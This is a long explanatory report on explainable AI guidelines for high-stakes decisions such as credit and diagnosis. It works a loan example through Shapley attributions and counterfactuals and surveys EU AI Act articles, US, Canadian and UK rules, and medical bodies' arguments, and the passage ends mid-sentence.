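# Guidelines for Explainable AI in High-Stakes Decisions: What They Require and What the Evidence Shows

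## What an AI explanation is and who reads it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods for describing an AI system's output to people or giving them reasons for it. The system might look for tumours in a scan, score loan applications or rank job candidates. The explanation might be a list of the inputs that most affected the output, a heatmap over the scan, a few similar past cases or a written paragraph.

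Explainable AI began around 1980 with expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules people had written (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020, *Questioning the AI*). Explaining such a program was fairly easy, because it could print the rule it had just applied. In an old example reproduced in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a program recommends a tax cut and prints the reason that tax cuts require high inflation and a trade deficit, and that both are present. A modern neural network contains no such rule. Its output depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can simply read a reason off them.

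Many researchers treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, as Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*. Others reserve "interpretability" for models whose workings a person can understand directly. The narrower use is more helpful here because it distinguishes two options for a bank or hospital, which can buy a complicated model and add explanations or use a model simple enough to need none.

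### High-stakes decisions

A decision is high-stakes if it seriously affects someone's health, liberty, income or rights. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, gives medical diagnosis, credit scoring, court work and hiring as typical cases.

Governments have drawn up longer lists. *Annex III* of the EU's AI Act covers eight areas, with uses that include judging a person's creditworthiness, filtering job applications, deciding who is eligible for public benefits and assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. The Act includes credit because the score determines a person's access to financial resources, according to Recital 58. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set a comparable test for federal agencies in its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output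 is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, and OMB presumes that patient diagnosis meets this test.

Neither the US nor the EU treats a decision as lower-stakes just because a human signs it. OMB allows a high-impact finding with or without human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), out for consultation since May 2026, argue that classification depends on a system's purpose, which a human in the loop does not change. There is a narrow exemption for systems that only do procedural or preparatory work, but the Commission adds that a provider cannot use it merely by requiring human involvement. This matters because explanations are meant to help in exactly this arrangement, where a model predicts and a person makes the final decision.

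### Three readers and their questions

Suppose a bank's model scores every loan applicant, and approval requires a score of at least 50. One applicant scores 40. At least three people may want an explanation of that score, each for a different purpose.

The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's score for a particular applicant. Dhar and colleagues call such readers operators and place doctors in the same group. They know their own field well and the technology poorly, and they are usually short of time. An explanation is useful to the officer if it helps them tell when the model is right and when it is wrong.

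A loan applicant who has been refused wants to know why and what she can do about it. She typically knows little about either lending or machine learning. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three aims she may have. She may want to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, or to learn what she would have to change to get a different result next time. An explanation can serve one of these aims without serving the others. How far the law entitles her to any explanation is a separate question.

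The auditor, who may work for a regulator or for the bank's own compliance department, wants to know whether the model assesses applicants accurately and lawfully. An explanation of one refusal helps little with that. Auditors mostly need what researchers call a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves over many inputs, while the officer and the applicant need a local one, which describes a single output.

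Developers read explanations too, to find faults in a model before anyone relies on it, and in practice they may be the main audience. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* and found that engineers were the most common readers of explanations. One company in the study supplied explanations of credit-risk models to financial institutions. Risk analysts reviewed the explanations before launch and the people making lending decisions could see them, but the company did not yet show them to applicants as reasons for the model's output. The interviews are several years old and the sample leaned towards members of one industry partnership, so the proportions may differ today or in other organisations.

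Liao and colleagues based a design method on this variety. They interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM, using a bank of questions that users might ask (why this output, why not another, what would it take to get a different one), and matched each question to the methods that could address it. *GFGE (2026)*, a proposal for a common framework for XAI methods, argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible explanation produced afterwards automatically meets the reader's need.

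### The kinds of explanation

The largest division is between explaining a finished model and building an interpretable one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the first approach as adding a second model meant to reproduce most of the behaviour of the original, which is a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. In the second approach, the developer restricts the model's form from the start so that people can read its rules or weights. A points table that a loan officer could add up by hand is an interpretable model. It serves as its own explanation, so the two cannot differ. Rudin adds that interpretability comes in degrees and depends on the field. A model that guarantees a higher income never lowers the score is easier to reason about than one without that guarantee,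 even if it is too complex to memorise.

Most of the methods in use belong to the first approach. The most common, including in the study by Bhatt and colleagues, is **feature attribution**, which gives each input, or feature, a number for how much it affected the output. For images the result is usually a **saliency map**, a heatmap whose bright regions are the pixels that counted most. One company in the Bhatt study, which analysed video of drivers' faces, used heatmaps to check its detectors and found that a model meant to recognise raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. Cheeks rise when people smile, so the mouth had been a good enough clue. Heatmaps are good at exposing this kind of problem but much worse at showing what the model does with the region they highlight. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the heatmaps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially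 alike.

A **counterfactual explanation** states what would have to differ in the input for the output to change. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program searches for the input closest to the real one on which the model gives a different answer. Somebody has to decide how to measure closeness, for example whether £15,000 of income is a bigger or smaller change than two more years at the same address. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account whether a person can change the feature at all.

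An **example-based explanation** shows similar past cases. A loan officer might see earlier applicants with nearly the same file and how the model scored them. A more ambitious version looks for the training cases that most influenced an output. An insurer in the Bhatt study hoped to use this to show drivers which past drivers had shaped their premium. The calculation was slow, and the cases it found were often outliers that influenced everyone's price and were quite unlike the driver who asked.

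A **written rationale** is a set of reasons for an output, written in ordinary prose by a language model. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read. A rationale for the loan might be that the applicant has missed payments and has held her job only briefly, so lending to her is risky. The score may not have been calculated that way, since a language model can write fluent reasons whether or not they match the calculation.

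### One loan application, worked through

The loan example can be worked out by hand if the bank's model uses only two features, missed payments and length of job history, and the bank compares every applicant with a reference applicant who has no missed payments and a long job history.

| Applicant | Score | Result (approval needs at least 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 80 | Approved |
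| Missed payments only | 60 | Approved |
| Short job history only | 70 | Approved |
| Both faults | 40 | Refused |

The applicant with both faults scores 40 points below the reference. Missed payments alone lower the score by 20 points, and a short job history alone lowers it by 10. The other 10 points are lost only when the two faults occur together, and it is not obvious which fault to attribute them to.

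The most popular answer comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing what a group has earned among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Lundberg and Lee, brought several attribution methods together under this idea and introduced the SHAP values that many practitioners now use. The attribution for a feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

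Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any group of features that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score of an applicant with the real applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when feature $i$ is added to $S$.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains the fraction in terms of a process that switches features one at a time, in random order, from the reference applicant's values to the real applicant's. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the score when $i$ switches, taken over all possible orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are only two orders, so each fraction is one half (*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*,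 2021).

If missed payments come first, the score falls from 80 to 60, a change of −20, and the short job history then takes it from 60 to 40, another −20. If the job history comes first, the score falls from 80 to 70, a change of −10, and the missed payments then take it from 70 to 40, which is −30. So:

- missed payments: ½ × (−20) + ½ × (−30) = **−25**
- short job history: ½ × (−10) + ½ × (−20) = **−15**
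- total: **−40**

The total equals the gap between 80 and 40 because Shapley values are additive feature attributions, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines as attributions that sum to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. The method assigned 5 of the 10 points of joint damage to each fault.

Lundberg and Lee partly justify the even split by proving that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The attributions must add up, as they do above. A feature on which the applicant matches the reference must get zero. And if someone changes the model so that a feature's contribution to every group is at least as large as before, its attribution must not fall. But the proof starts from a fixed $v$, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of $v$ also matters. In the loan example, a different reference applicant would give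 different numbers. The number of scores needed also doubles with each added feature, from four for two features to more than a million for twenty, so practical tools estimate the values.

The counterfactual explanation for the same applicant is that either of two changes alone would bring approval. She would score 70 without the missed payments, or 60 with a longer job history, and both scores are above 50.

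The two explanations could easily lead her to do different things. She cannot undo the missed payments, though the attributions rank them first and a reader might conclude that she must fix them. Her job history has a smaller attribution, but it gets longer with every month she stays in work, and that change is enough by itself.

She also cannot work out the counterfactual from the attributions. Adding back the 15 points for job history suggests a score of 55, but the model would give her 60. If the bank's threshold were 60, she would wrongly expect another refusal. The two scores differ because −15 is an average over the orders in which the two faults can be added, while her score next time depends only on the order in which she already has missed payments. An applicant can use the attributions to see how the 40 points divide between the two faults, but needs the counterfactual to see what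 would lead to approval.

Neither explanation shows whether 40 is the right score. Suppose the credit bureau has confused the applicant with a namesake, and the missed payments belong to somebody else. The attributions are still −25 and −15, and the counterfactual still holds. Both explanations also stay the same if the record is correct but the model penalizes short job histories far more than actual defaults would justify, because they describe the model without comparing it with what borrowers went on to do. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes what someone believes, and that such beliefs "need not reflect reality"; their example is a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. An explanation may still prompt a check. An applicant who reads "missed payments" can spot the error if she knows she has never missed one. But to find out whether the model penalizes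 short job histories too heavily in general, the bank would need repayment data.

### Faithfulness, reliance and automation bias

Four more terms describe how this can go wrong. The first, **faithfulness**, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. A letter that gives the applicant's low income as the reason is unfaithful, because the bank's model has no income input.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly without being faithful to how the model works, so testing its predictions is not enough. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and would then wrongly attribute them to a feature the first model never used. In the bank's case, young people tend to have short job histories, so an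 explanation that cites youth might match most of the scores and still misdescribe how the model reached them.

The remaining terms concern the person who uses the model, and they assume that its advice was either right or wrong. **Over-reliance** is following AI advice that is wrong, as when the officer goes along with the 40 and refuses an applicant who would have repaid. **Under-reliance** is rejecting AI advice that is right, as when the officer overrides the 40, lends the money, and the applicant defaults. The bank will notice the second error much more easily than the first, because a default leaves a loss in its accounts, while nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

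**Automation bias** is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion despite conflicting evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance, though a loan officer who has only the score can over-rely on it without automation bias. A clear case of automation bias is an officer who has a letter from the credit bureau confirming that the missed payments belong to someone else with the applicant's name, but still refuses the loan because the system's score is 40.

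## What laws and guidelines ask for

Organisations that use AI in high-stakes decisions are subject to a few laws, which regulators can enforce with fines, and a much larger body of advice, from government frameworks to consensus statements by researchers. The advice often explicitly calls for explanations. The laws mostly have looser requirements, such as enough transparency for a professional to use the system properly, and are more specific about accuracy figures, competent staff and monitoring.

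The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of the laws. It divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A company that sells credit-scoring software is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both.

### Article 13: output the deployer can interpret

Article 13 is the closest the EU AI Act comes to a general requirement for explainable AI. It requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this article, as shown by the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

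The article does not specify an explanation method or a test of faithfulness. It requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" and leaves the rest to the provider. One vendor might sell the bank an interpretable points table, another a neural network with feature attributions, and a third a neural network that gives only a score, with thorough instructions for reading it. All three could argue that the bank can interpret the output, and no court can decide whether they are right before the article applies.

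The article is much more specific about the system's instructions for use. These must give the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. Article 15 also requires the accuracy figures. The requirement on explanations is weaker, because the instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information "relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such capacity therefore seems to have nothing to report.

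In the loan example, the vendor must tell the bank how accurate the model is overall, but it may not have to supply the breakdown of one applicant's lost points (−25 and −15). The accuracy figure helps a loan officer decide how far to trust the scores in general, but it doesn't help her identify the applicants the model has scored wrongly.

On its overview page for the Act, the European Commission explains the need for the law by noting that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone was treated unfairly in hiring or in a claim for benefits. Article 13 does not fully match this reason, because it helps the employer or the benefits office understand the system but gives the job applicant or claimant no direct help.

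### Article 14: people who can oversee the system

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
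- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override its output;
- interrupt the system or stop it.

Explanations fall under the third item, as one possible aid to reading an output. The article is written on the assumption that such tools help an overseer read outputs correctly, and experiments have tested whether they do.

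The duty is also only to enable oversight. If the bank's software has a clear override button and a warning about automation bias, the vendor has probably complied, even if a tired loan officer accepts every score for a month. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts the awareness duty on providers, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system, and that a regulator would struggle to enforce a duty about what somebody is aware of. An officer who has three minutes per file and a manager who queries each override has good reason to accept the score, even if she has been trained about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least connect the duty to evidence.

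For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of names, the Act requires more than awareness. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. An inspector can verify these confirmations from the records, which is hard to do for awareness.

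### Article 26: what the user organisation must do

Article 26 of the Act, published in full on the European Commission's help site, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority and support depend on the employer, not the software. A loan officer who understands the model well but needs a manager's signature for every override arguably lacks the authority. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per case or amount of training.

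Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A financial institution that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having met the general monitoring duty.

Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of the systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment tools, must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make a decision about them. The applicant with the score of 40 would learn from this notice that software took part in the decision, but not why she got that score. Article 86 separately covers reasons for individual decisions.

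### Article 4 and the 2026 amendment

Article 4 is about AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI in an informed way. It covers all AI systems, high-risk or not, and has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, weakened this requirement in July 2026.

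Under the amended AI Act, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The amended article does not set "a sufficient level" of literacy as the standard, although White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), still refers to one. A company that runs a reasonable course and keeps a record of it has probably complied, even if its staff learn little.

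The European Parliament and Council give their reasons for the change in recital 8 of the amendment, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They cite the experience of stakeholders and "data" showing that strict literacy duties burden companies, especially small ones, but they do not identify the data. They also call AI literacy crucial for making informed decisions about deploying AI, but cite no evidence that literacy training improves those decisions. The amendment does not change the Article 26 training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems, so a hospital or bank will still have to train these staff once that article applies.

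The amendment also postpones the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already come under EU product-safety law, including medical devices.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 all follow this timetable. A bank's credit model therefore comes under them eight months before most diagnostic software does.

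The duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A credit model that a vendor first sells in 2027 and does not significantly change could stay outside the rules for years, and under recital 39 the vendor may keep selling copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

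The duties on medical software may also change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives protection equivalent to the Act's, and it may then limit how far Articles 9 to 15, among others, apply to the products concerned. Medical device law is eligible, so makers of diagnostic software could follow device rules instead of parts of Articles 13 and 14, provided the overall level of protection does not fall.

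### Missing guidelines and standards

Article 13 is worded so openly that much depends on the documents meant to fill in the details. The European Commission planned to publish guidelines during 2026 on the practical application of the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. None seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, and they refer to the guidelines on requirements as still to come. Even the final versions will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

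Harmonised standards carry more legal weight. In May 2023 the Commission asked European standards bodies to write these technical specifications. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

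The two standards most relevant to explanations are unfinished. The draft on transparency offers terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN published the draft on human oversight in Germany as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment on it until 7 October 2026. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

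Before then, organisations can get help from national authorities. For example, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a full guideline on Article 14. The guideline is advisory, and following it does not bring the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does.

### The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom

In the United States, medical software that explains its recommendations well can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device, and so does not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record. It must support or advise a health professional. And the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation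 independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads scans fails the condition on images, however good its explanations are. For other software, the FDA's 2022 guidance on the law recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results. The guidance also excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, on the ground that a clinician in an emergency has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. American developers can therefore gain an exemption by showing doctors the basis for their software's recommendations, but the EU offers no comparable benefit and requires developers to meet Article 13 in any case.

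The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In the framework, explainability refers to how a system works, and interpretability to what its output means given its purpose. NIST's earlier *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) went further. Under its principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, users should be able to understand these explanations, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached its outputs, and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. Few official documents state the third principle, faithfulness, so plainly.

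OMB memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide for human oversight. Agencies must also give people affected by a decision access to human review or appeal where appropriate. The memorandum's minimum practices do not include explaining individual outputs.

The Canadian Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to explain administrative decisions that software makes or helps officials make. A department first answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the lowest level, a general explanation of common results can be enough, for instance on a web page. At the higher levels, a department that refuses someone a benefit or service must include a meaningful explanation with the refusal. At the top two levels, a human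 must make the final decision.

Canadian banks come under a different document, Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal banking supervisor. It covers both AI and older statistical models. OSFI expects banks to manage the risk of each model from design to retirement, with closer scrutiny for riskier ones. The guideline is meant to protect banks from bad models, and a refused borrower cannot use it to demand reasons for the decision.

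The most extensive official advice on explaining decisions to the people affected is *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, and how the organisation has dealt with fairness, with safety and performance, and with the system's wider impact. Most XAI methods address only the reasons. The guidance is unusual in drawing on some research with the public. The ICO and the Turing Institute convened citizens' juries, whose members cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice than in medical scenarios, where they put accuracy first. The juries were small and gave opinions on hypothetical cases, so they are evidence of what people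 want from an explanation but not of what they would do with one.

Several of these documents have changed since the start of 2025:

| Document | Status | Change since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | High-risk duties postponed and literacy duty softened, July 2026 |
| FDA guidance on decision support software | Advice on a binding statute | Revised January 2026; looser on software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate |
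| NIST framework | Voluntary | White House plan of July 2025 called for a revision, on subjects other than explanation |
| OMB M-25-21 | Binding on US federal agencies | Issued April 2025 in place of a 2024 memorandum |
| Canada's directive | Binding on federal departments | Amended 2025 |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Supervisor's expectations of banks and insurers | Final version September 2025; takes effect May 2027 |
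| ICO guidance | Advice | Under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |

### Guidelines proposed by researchers

Researchers have tended to ask for more than lawmakers, particularly in medicine. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2025) is a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare by 117 experts from 50 countries. It has 30 recommendations under six principles, including explainability. It recommends that developers first establish with the intended users whether they need explanations and what kind, then evaluate the explanations with those users, including whether they are correct and how they affect the users.

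This order of work differs from Article 13's. Under *FUTURE-AI*, a hospital and a developer could conclude that radiologists have no use for a saliency map and spend the money on something else. The guideline also calls for training materials, human oversight, regular audits and a study of whether the tool is clinically useful and safe. It is based on agreement among experts, whom the organisers surveyed in several rounds. That is a reasonable way to collect experience, but the experts' agreement that developers should evaluate explanations doesn't show that explanations help.

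Proposals for user training vary more. *What Is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) draws on earlier research to list 17 competencies for the general public, including recognising AI and knowing its strengths and weaknesses. Much of the list is remote from the work of a loan officer who needs to know when a particular model goes wrong. *DECIDE-AI* (Vasey and colleagues, 2022), a guideline on reporting early clinical trials of AI decision support, is more practical. It asks researchers to report how users became familiar with the system, including any training, so that readers can judge whether a result depended on this preparation.

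### Eight recurring recommendations

Eight demands recur across these documents, and their legal force varies widely. Statutes rarely cite studies, so a duty is not in itself weaker when the law gives no evidence for it, but the evidence then has to come from elsewhere.

1. Fit the explanation to its reader. Article 13 requires instructions that deployers can understand, and NIST, the ICO and *FUTURE-AI* apply the same idea to explanations themselves. The ICO can point to its citizens' juries. NIST's report on the four principles draws on research showing that different audiences need different explanations.

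2. Make the explanation faithful. NIST asks for this directly, and *FUTURE-AI* asks developers to check that explanations are correct. The AI Act requires correct instructions for use but has no explicit rule that an explanation of a particular output must match what the model did. Binding law is weakest here. NIST discusses relevant research, including evidence that people often explain their own decisions inaccurately.

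3. State the system's limits and error rates. Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act make this a firm duty of providers, and the FDA recommends that developers describe their validation results. NIST adds that a system should not operate outside the conditions for which it is suited. The Act comes with no evidence on whether a user who knows a model's overall accuracy relies on it more sensibly.

4. Give a competent person the power to override. Articles 14 and 26 require this for high-risk systems, and Canada requires a human final decision at its top two impact levels. OMB demands human oversight of high-impact AI. None of them cites evidence that overseers catch a useful share of errors, although Article 14 concedes the difficulty by naming automation bias.

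5. Train the users. Article 26 requires trained overseers, and Article 9 requires providers to offer deployers training where appropriate. Article 4 now asks only for support for literacy in general. OMB and *FUTURE-AI* also call for training. The only data that the EU invoked when it softened Article 4 concerned the cost of compliance.

6. Test explanations with their real users. This is mainly a demand by researchers, and *FUTURE-AI* makes it most clearly, on the strength of expert consensus. Article 9 obliges providers to test a high-risk system against predefined measures before sale, but it does not mention testing its explanations or involving the people who will read them. A vendor could meet every testing duty in Article 9 without once showing a loan officer its attributions.

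7. Give affected people reasons they can contest. Canada's directive requires a meaningful explanation with a refusal at all but the lowest impact level, and the ICO advises organisations on how to write one. The ICO's juries support the view that people want reasons, more in some settings than in others. Article 26 of the AI Act requires only notice that a system is in use, while Article 86, data protection law and credit notices deal with reasons.

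8. Monitor use and revise. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor, and Article 9 requires providers to review risks throughout a system's life. OMB, OSFI and *FUTURE-AI* make similar demands. The Act offers no studies in support, and the duty is harder to fulfil than it looks, because a bank never learns which of its refusals were mistakes.

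## The case for requiring explanations

Most supporters of compulsory explanations begin with accountability. Somebody has to answer for a refused loan or a missed tumour, and supporters doubt that a person can do so if a bare score was all she had to go on. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A named person answers for each high-stakes decision.
2. Nobody can answer for following advice whose basis they cannot examine.
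3. An explanation lets the person examine the basis of an AI system's advice.
4. Therefore regulators or professional bodies should require explanations for AI advice on high-stakes decisions.

Few supporters write out all four steps. Regulators, professional bodies and researchers each tend to defend the step closest to their own work.

### Who holds each premise

Medical licensing boards are the firmest in insisting that a named person be accountable, since they can discipline a doctor but not a program. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards, makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. Under the Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial Augmented Intelligence*, this holds no matter who brought the AI into the practice,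 including when the doctor's hospital bought it.

The American Medical Association (AMA) argues that nobody can answer for advice they cannot examine. According to the council report behind its 2025 policy, an unexplainable tool takes the clinician's training out of the decision, because she may feel compelled to act on information without knowing where it came from or being able to judge its accuracy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adds that investigators need to trace a system's reasoning after an accident to diagnose the failure and assign responsibility. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is less strict. It does not want black boxes banned outright, because patients may benefit from them, but it expects a doctor to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the AI reached its output.

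XAI researchers argue that explanations make it possible to examine a model's decisions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) describe a plausibility check in which clinicians compare the model's reasons with their own knowledge, look for errors or bias, and decide whether to override it. A loan officer could use the same check to notice that the missed payments counted against an applicant belong to someone else with the same name.

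The US exemption from device regulation relies on this premise too. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, the exemption covers only software meant to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. This makes sense only if the professional's review protects patients well enough to replace the regulator's.

The AMA reaches the same conclusion, and *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) describes its policy. Explainable tools with safety and efficacy data should be the norm in clinical care, with rare and justified exceptions. An explanation counts only if a qualified human can interpret it and act on it, and an independent body, not the developer, decides whether it meets that standard. Trade secrets do not excuse a missing explanation, and explainability does not replace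 randomised trials. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the association called for laws requiring insurers that use AI to refuse cover to disclose the tool's specific clinical logic, evidence and version history to the doctor and the patient.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing else could serve the same purpose as an explanation. A bank could instead give its loan officer results from tests of the model. Supporters of requiring explanations reply that these results describe how the model performs across a group of applicants, while the officer has to justify a decision about one.

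*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. Opponents note that doctors prescribe many drugs, including paracetamol, without fully knowing how the drugs work. One supporter replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which factors she weighed, and can withhold it from a patient whose age or ethnicity the trials hardly covered. Blackman and Veerapen are unconvinced, because she could also compare the patient with the people in a black-box model's training data. They found no consensus among the papers and no trend towards one over time.

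### Finding faults before use

Explanations can also expose a model's faults before anyone relies on it. For example, heatmaps revealed that one company's raised-cheek detector was using the mouth. An accuracy figure can hide such a fault, because a model that uses the wrong clue still gives mostly correct answers when that clue usually coincides with the right one.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) describes further cases. Researchers have used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's output, to find mislabelled examples and accidental patterns in the training data. Activation patching, which swaps parts of a model's internal calculation between inputs and records what changes, may reveal when a language model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details in a clinical prediction.

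This reason supports a different rule from the accountability argument. Here the explanations are for engineers or auditors, who usually have access to the model's internals, so the natural rule would require providers to examine their own models before sale, not to give loan officers explanations. Orgad and colleagues also concede that their successful cases are a small fraction of the research, and that most of the methods need access to a model's weights, which the owners of many leading systems keep private.

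### The duty to give reasons

Professionals often have to justify their decisions, whether or not they used AI. According to FSMB, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to say why, and following it without a rationale, "no matter how positive the outcome may be", may fall below the standard of care. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document the reason. Doctors must also be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options themselves when they ask for a patient's consent.

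A doctor could do most of this without an explanation of the model. Likewise, a loan officer can justify a refusal from the missed payments in the file without knowing that they lowered the score by 25 points. But the medical boards also ask for an interpretation of how the AI arrived at its output, which an unexplained score cannot provide. Blackman and Veerapen dispute that doctors need this interpretation. They compare AI tools with clinical practice guidelines and argue that a doctor can use an unexplained tool with due diligence.

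Courts may decide how much the duty to explain covers. *Who moved my scan?*, a 2025 paper on regulating healthcare AI, treats explainability as partly a question of liability and suggests that clinicians who now care more about accuracy than explainability may change their minds as malpractice rules develop.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians tend to say they want explanations. In a Romanian survey, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, 87.8% of respondents would not trust an AI recommendation if they could not verify its reasoning. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed each of 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems five synthetic patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule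 listing conditions sufficient for the alarm.

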